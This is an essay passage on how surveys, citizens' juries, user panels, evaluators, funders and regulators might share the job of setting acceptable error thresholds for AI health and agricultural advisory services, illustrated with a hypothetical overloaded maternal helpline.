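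The design of a survey can also affect its answer. *Public preferences for using quantitative faecal immunochemical test versus colonoscopy*, another British study of bowel cancer testing, found that patients' preferences implied a low threshold for referral, but it asked about missed cancers and not false alarms. When 100 people ranked features of ovarian cancer screening for *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, their four priorities were false positives, false negatives, overdiagnosis and deaths.

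### What juries and farmer panels have done

Defenders of public participation reply that people can weigh trade-offs if they have enough time and information. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British juries of 18 people that each met for five days in 2019. Jurors chose between a system that fully explained its decisions but was less accurate than a human expert, one that matched an expert and gave a partial explanation, and one that beat experts but explained nothing. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 33 chose it for matching donated kidneys, but only eight chose it for a criminal justice decision. The jurors evidently distinguished between settings, although the researchers had fixed the error rates in advance.

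An Australian jury recommended that AI systems be required to perform at least as well as current standard practice before approval. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, invited 6,000 households and selected 30 people for the jury, which worked online and in person over 18 days. The jury also wanted an independent body, chaired by someone from outside the health system and its investors, to oversee AI in health care.

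The comparator in that rule would be much easier to beat in a neglected rural clinic than in Sydney, so a jury elsewhere might choose different wording. Juries also aren't cheap. The Australian jurors received A$1,015 each, or about A$30,000 in total, on top of travel and staff costs. Only 109 eligible people responded to the 6,000 invitations, so the jurors were probably more interested in the subject than most Australians. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an editorial about the jury, says the jury's real value depends on whether anyone carries out its recommendations.

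The Irish, British and Australian juries all took place in rich countries. Evidence from low-resource settings is thinner, but it suggests that the method can work there:

- In Kampala, Waitt, Nakyeyune and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting citizens’ jury methodology for use in Uganda*, held a two-day jury on using electronic medical records for research. They used film, painting and drama to help jurors discuss the evidence. The jurors unanimously supported the use of records, subject to consent and data protection.
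- In Mali, farmers met in 2006 to consider whether the country should introduce genetically modified crops, according to DemocracyNext's *Deliberative Democracy in Africa*. They advised against it.
- In India, Serban, in *Deliberating AI in India*, reports a national exercise on AI in general that began with a survey of 1,068 people. Of the 570 people in the deliberation and control groups, 271 completed the final survey.

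None of these exercises set an error threshold for an advisory system. Developers of existing services have mostly asked users for other kinds of help. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how technical and medical experts worked out the Indian chatbot's criteria together, including a ban on speculating about the sex of a fetus. Women who used the platform supplied real questions for the tests.

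Farmers in India and Kenya are testing FarmerChat between 2025 and 2027, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*. They comment on clarity, trust, tone and cultural relevance, while a separate review covers technical accuracy. Digital Green's paid reviewers in Bihar had more power because they could rewrite answers. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* describes them as a team of four drawn from extension officers, agronomists and lead farmer trainers. They agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, but less often on practices such as whether to use organic or chemical treatment. Farmers' own priorities matter most for questions about practices, and a panel of ordinary farmers could reasonably answer them differently from a panel of specialists.

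A panel drawn only from current users would leave out many of the people a service is meant to reach. In Kenya, women are 15–25% less likely than men to have access to digital climate advice, according to CGIAR's *Mind the gap*. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* warns that participation in African biomedical policy can hide exclusion when organisers don't invest in literacy, access and representation. To avoid this, a helpline would have to pay for panel members' travel and childcare, and recruit women who don't own a phone.

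### Independent evaluators and funders

An outside evaluator has no product to defend and can compare several services on the same test. A funder can also withhold money, which matters most where no regulator is active. Whenever a funder renews a grant, it already judges what errors are acceptable, so stating the threshold beforehand would make that judgement easier to challenge.

However, an evaluator can be independent of the developer and still not be accountable to users. A woman in Bihar has no vote in how a foundation in Seattle is run. Evaluators may also depend on developers for contracts, and funders may want the projects they fund to succeed. Skill in measuring errors doesn't give an evaluator any special authority to decide how bad each error is.

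Supporters could answer the last objection by limiting evaluators to measuring and publishing. That would be useful, but someone else would then have to set the weights. A funder could ask a panel of users to set them and make the result a condition of its grant.

### An overloaded helpline

A hypothetical maternal helpline receives 1,000 messages a day, of which 20 describe emergencies. Its software escalates 200 messages to nurses, including 16 of the emergencies, but the nurses can answer only 150, which they take in order of arrival. At the end of the day, everyone still waiting gets an automatic reply telling them to go to hospital. The managers are considering a lower operating threshold, which would escalate 300 messages.

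| Per day | Current setting | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies a nurse answers | 12 | 9 |
| Emergencies that get only the late automatic reply | 4 | 9 |
| Emergencies the software misses | 4 | 2 |
| Women without an emergency sent to hospital by the automatic reply | 46 | 141 |

The change would halve missed emergencies but more than double late warnings. Counting only the emergencies, the change would reduce harm if a late warning is less than 40% as harmful as no warning. A few hours' delay may be almost as bad as a miss for heavy bleeding, but may matter much less for symptoms that get worse over several days.

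The software now catches 80% of emergencies and would catch 90% after the change, so a regulator that required 90% sensitivity would force the helpline to make it. A health ministry might oppose the change because 95 more women without an emergency would arrive at its hospitals each day. A rule about the software's sensitivity would also not cover how long women wait for a nurse.

The deployer's staff can see the queue and would probably keep the current setting. Concern about liability might instead lead them to choose a threshold that misses fewer emergencies but lengthens the queue. A woman could more easily show that the software had missed her emergency than that the new threshold had delayed her reply.

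Women who might use the helpline would probably favour the change if they considered only missed cases and false alarms. The change adds about 48 needless hospital trips for each extra emergency found, far fewer than the British patients accepted. The full table might change their minds, because it shows that fewer women with emergencies would speak to a nurse. Women who live near a hospital might still support the lower threshold, while those who would have to hire a car might not.

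An evaluator would want to measure how much harm the delays cause, perhaps by trying the lower threshold on alternate weeks, which could take months. A funder might be able to act sooner by paying for another nurse. At the current threshold, if the nurses could answer 50 more messages a day, they would reach all 16 detected emergencies, and nobody would get the late automatic reply. Fischhoff and colleagues observed that the options people consider often determine the decision, and here someone who controls only the threshold may not be able to choose the best option.

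### Arrangements that divide the decision

Several parties could share the decision, since each has something the others lack. They could most easily start by publishing the threshold. King and colleagues recommend keeping a record of the test questions, the rules for judging answers and the limits a chatbot must meet, so that a team can repeat the test after a change. If the team published that record before testing, outsiders could object to the limits and see whether the team later relaxed them. But a developer could tune its system to the published questions, so an evaluator should keep some of them secret. The overloaded helpline would need to publish a limit on waiting times as well as on missed emergencies.

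A severe-error veto would prevent a good average score from hiding a dangerous fault. The Utah framework leaves the final decision to the developers and project leaders, so an outside clinician with the power to halt release would be a stronger safeguard. But a test of 100 replies would almost certainly miss a severe error that occurs once in 10,000, while a busy live service could produce several a month. Closing the whole service after each one would leave most users without help, so after launch the veto should normally suspend only the topic or language where the error occurred.

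Staged release can find rarer faults while limiting the number of people exposed to them. Suppose a helpline lets a new version answer 1,000 messages, has a nurse check every reply the same day, and stops if she finds three or more severe errors. This rule will stop the release about 88% of the time if the true rate of severe errors is five per 1,000, and about 8% of the time if it is one per 1,000. The helpline has to choose these numbers before it sees any results, because managers who are pleased with a new system can find reasons to excuse a third error. Someone outside the team should be able to enforce the rule. The checks take nurses' time, so an overloaded service would need extra staff for the trial.

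Making whoever sets the threshold compensate people harmed by errors would discourage careless choices. If a ministry ordered a helpline to escalate fewer messages to protect its hospitals, it would have to pay when the software missed an emergency as a result. This works best for ministries and for deployers with money or insurance. It makes little sense for a panel of patients, who would be compensating themselves. An evaluator that had to pay for every error but gained nothing from good advice might set a threshold that no service could meet. Compensation can't make up for a death, so the other safeguards are still needed.

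At the overloaded helpline, a panel of women could judge how bad a late warning is compared with a missed emergency. They could also discuss adding nurses. An evaluator could measure the delays, and the deployer could choose a setting that reflects the panel's judgment. The regulator could enforce the stopping rule, and the deployer, or any ministry that overrode the deployer's choice, could pay compensation. No service described here has published an arrangement with all of these parts. Setting one up would take time, and the current setting misses four emergencies a day. The helpline could save some of that time by consulting the panel before launch, since the women's views on delay would still be useful when the software or the number of nurses changed.
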